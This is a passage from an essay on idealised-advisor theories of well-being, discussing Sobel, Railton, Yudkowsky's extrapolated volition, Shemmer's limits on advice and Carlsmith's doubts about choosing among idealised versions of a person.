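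4. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would therefore have to change her personality completely from one to the other.
5. Such an adviser would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a person is hard to imagine, but doesn't show that she is impossible.

Sobel made a related argument in 1994. An adviser who only hears reports of a life may not know what living it is like. If she lives the possible lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. For example, after many first kisses, she can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone would. She could forget each life before starting the next, but then she might praise each life while living it. To compare these verdicts, she would have to remember all the lives, which brings back the problem of how one mind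 can appreciate them all.

Sobel says that Velleman and Loeb also doubted that anyone could perfectly forecast every possible life. Brandt's procedure shows that a perfect forecast is hard to specify even for a single fact. The woman who fears dogs could picture a wagging tail, a bitten hand or a table of injury statistics. All three could be accurate and vivid, yet each could leave her with different desires.

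*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post, reconstructs Sobel's 1994 argument and describes several replies to it. Anton Tupa argued that an adviser could judge a life from factual knowledge without taking the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell suggested comparing lives in pairs and accepting some imprecision, as people do with ice cream. The post's own reply is that requiring the adviser never to make a mistake seems too strong, because we can invent cases in which an agent with any moral system would err. Without that requirement, the adviser could know less and sometimes contradict herself.

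Allowing for mistakes by the adviser makes sense only if something other than the adviser's verdict determines the person's good, as the facts about Lonnie's body do in Railton's theory. A commenter on the post offers a better reply for theories in which the verdict itself makes a life good. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. As with partial reference, she could keep the preferences that all the versions share and accept that the others are indefinite.

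A theorist might also avoid comparing lives from the outside. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, and that her preferences between two lives don't determine which is better. This removes the need for an adviser who can occupy every point of view. But it would also count her enjoyment in full even if someone had altered her to enjoy whatever happened, so it is of little use for finding out what she cared about before the change.

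### More knowledge, more arguments and more self-understanding

Like the rigid reading that excludes the murder pill, Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition starts from a person's mind as it is now, and it doesn't require an adviser who has lived every life. According to Arbital, it then extends her way of making decisions so that she knows more, considers more arguments, and understands and controls herself better.

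Extra knowledge can often leave her original aim unchanged. In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring him lemonade because you think he would want it if he knew. This is right if he wanted a cold drink but wrong if he needed orange juice for a cake, and you can't tell which he wanted from knowing what is in the refrigerator.

Arguments may affect a person's aims as well as his choice of means. For example, a man might want revenge on the Capulet family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes his mind. If he already cared about civilisation, he learned from the talk that this aim conflicted with his wish for revenge; otherwise, he gained a new aim.

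Self-understanding raises a different problem. A person thinks she campaigns against green shoes out of kindness, then sees a printout of her emotions that shows a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them. She might drop the campaign. But both the bitterness and the wish not to act on it were hers. Arbital acknowledges that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. A theorist who gives the wish priority needs a reason other than its being a desire about another desire.

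### Telling valid arguments from mere alterations

An idealised person would encounter many inputs, and some might change her mind without giving her a reason, such as Arbital's example of a rotating spiral pattern that hacks the brain. A procedure that included every mind-changing input would include the spiral, so the theorist needs a way to exclude it, preferably without first deciding what the person ought to value.

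He could allow only true statements and valid reasoning. That would exclude the spiral, which states nothing, and an orator who persuades people that two plus two is five. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a novel that turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would have this effect on her might regard it as brainwashing now and as a revelation after reading it. The rule would also exclude music, travel and friendship, which can teach people what they value.

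Another test is whether the same method could have made her believe anything. If an orator could have converted her to any cause, his success is no evidence for the one he chose. But people become attached to their home town or family in much the same way, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there, and few would call this brainwashing. The egoist novel passes the test if it works only because of what it says about egoism.

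A theorist might instead borrow methods that work in subjects where we can check the answers, such as mathematics and physics. This would give him a reason, independent of anyone's values, to distrust the orator. But these methods wouldn't settle how to weigh a simple moral principle against a strong intuition about a particular case. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics because physical laws tend to be simple, but that doesn't show that a person's values are simple.

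So the theorist can make part of the separation without relying on the values at issue, by excluding lies, invalid inferences and methods that also produce false beliefs about checkable matters. He needs a further standard for the novel. Arbital proposes using conditions that we would endorse for distinguishing valid arguments from those that merely change our minds. The choice of procedure then depends partly on the person's own values. Yudkowsky argued that these have to be the values she starts with, not the ones she ends up with.

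### Limiting the procedure by the original person's standards

Shemmer proposes a stricter limit on Railton's adviser. The adviser may want a person to have a desire only if it would be rational for her to adopt it when she learns that the adviser wants her to. This requires a justification that she, or someone she has good reason to trust, could understand.

Suppose she is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin. The adviser can pass this test when he warns her, because she wants to stay alive and could check what is in the glass. If he has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, he can't justify it to her by anything she already accepts, so he shouldn't want her to convert. The same limit would prevent an adviser who has read the egoist novel from recommending egoism to an altruist.

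The limit also rules out some harmless advice. Suppose she has eaten only chocolate ice cream, and her adviser has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the adviser's experience doesn't justify the advice unless vanilla serves one of her existing goals. She might reply that she wants pleasure and vanilla would give her more. Shemmer answers that a theory that explains pleasure and well-being by desires can't rely on pleasure here. He concludes that the limited theory conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

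Sobel holds that butter pecan ice cream can suit him even if he has never wanted it, as long as he would like it if he tried it. This seems right about what is good for him. But Shemmer's limit gives a better account of what someone already cares about, because it prevents the adviser from adding new fundamental preferences. However, it also preserves the person's present mistakes about values, including any mistakes about which arguments to accept.

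### Carlsmith on choosing between idealisations

Carlsmith used to find it plausible that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value, but he doubts that any one version has the authority to settle the question. He imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons he can't understand, and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It might see something precious that he can't, or it might have become alien to him. Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value with full information, and doubts that the answer would have much authority over the ant.

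Full information may not produce a single idealised version of a person, because the result can depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose someone values an adventurous life at 12 and a quiet one at 4. One true story would double the value she gives to a quiet life, and another would add 3 to it. If she hears the doubling story first, a quiet life ends up worth 4 × 2 + 3 = 11, so she prefers adventure. If she hears it second, a quiet life ends up worth (4 + 3) × 2 = 14, so she prefers the quiet life.

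Railton raised this worry himself. He suggested that if the order of changes makes no difference, one could reach A+ through a series of small changes with fairly definite effects. He also thought that people's desires tend to vary with their beliefs, so a complete set of beliefs might fix a person's desires. He called both big "ifs". Carlsmith is more doubtful. He thinks that if facts can't tell someone how to resolve a conflict between her basic values now, more facts may not help.

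A person could choose the idealisation procedure by her present standards, but these may conflict or be mistaken. If she instead uses the standards she would have after idealisation, she must first decide which idealisation to use. She could have a committee of copies of herself check each step, and another committee check the first, but there is no obvious place to stop.

Carlsmith allows that the different versions may agree on a lot. If none of the plausible ones wants to spend her life eating bricks or torturing cats, it would be a mistake for her to do so. Where they disagree, he thinks she can treat them as advisers and choose how far to trust each one. He thinks she may even reject a version that all the procedures agree on. When a friend worried that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend didn't have to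 accept that self's values.

This seems a reasonable answer for someone whose present values leave a question open. When she chooses between the puppies and the mirrors, she may be deciding what she will care about, since there may be no earlier answer to discover. But a woman who has taken the murder pill is just as free to ignore her earlier self.
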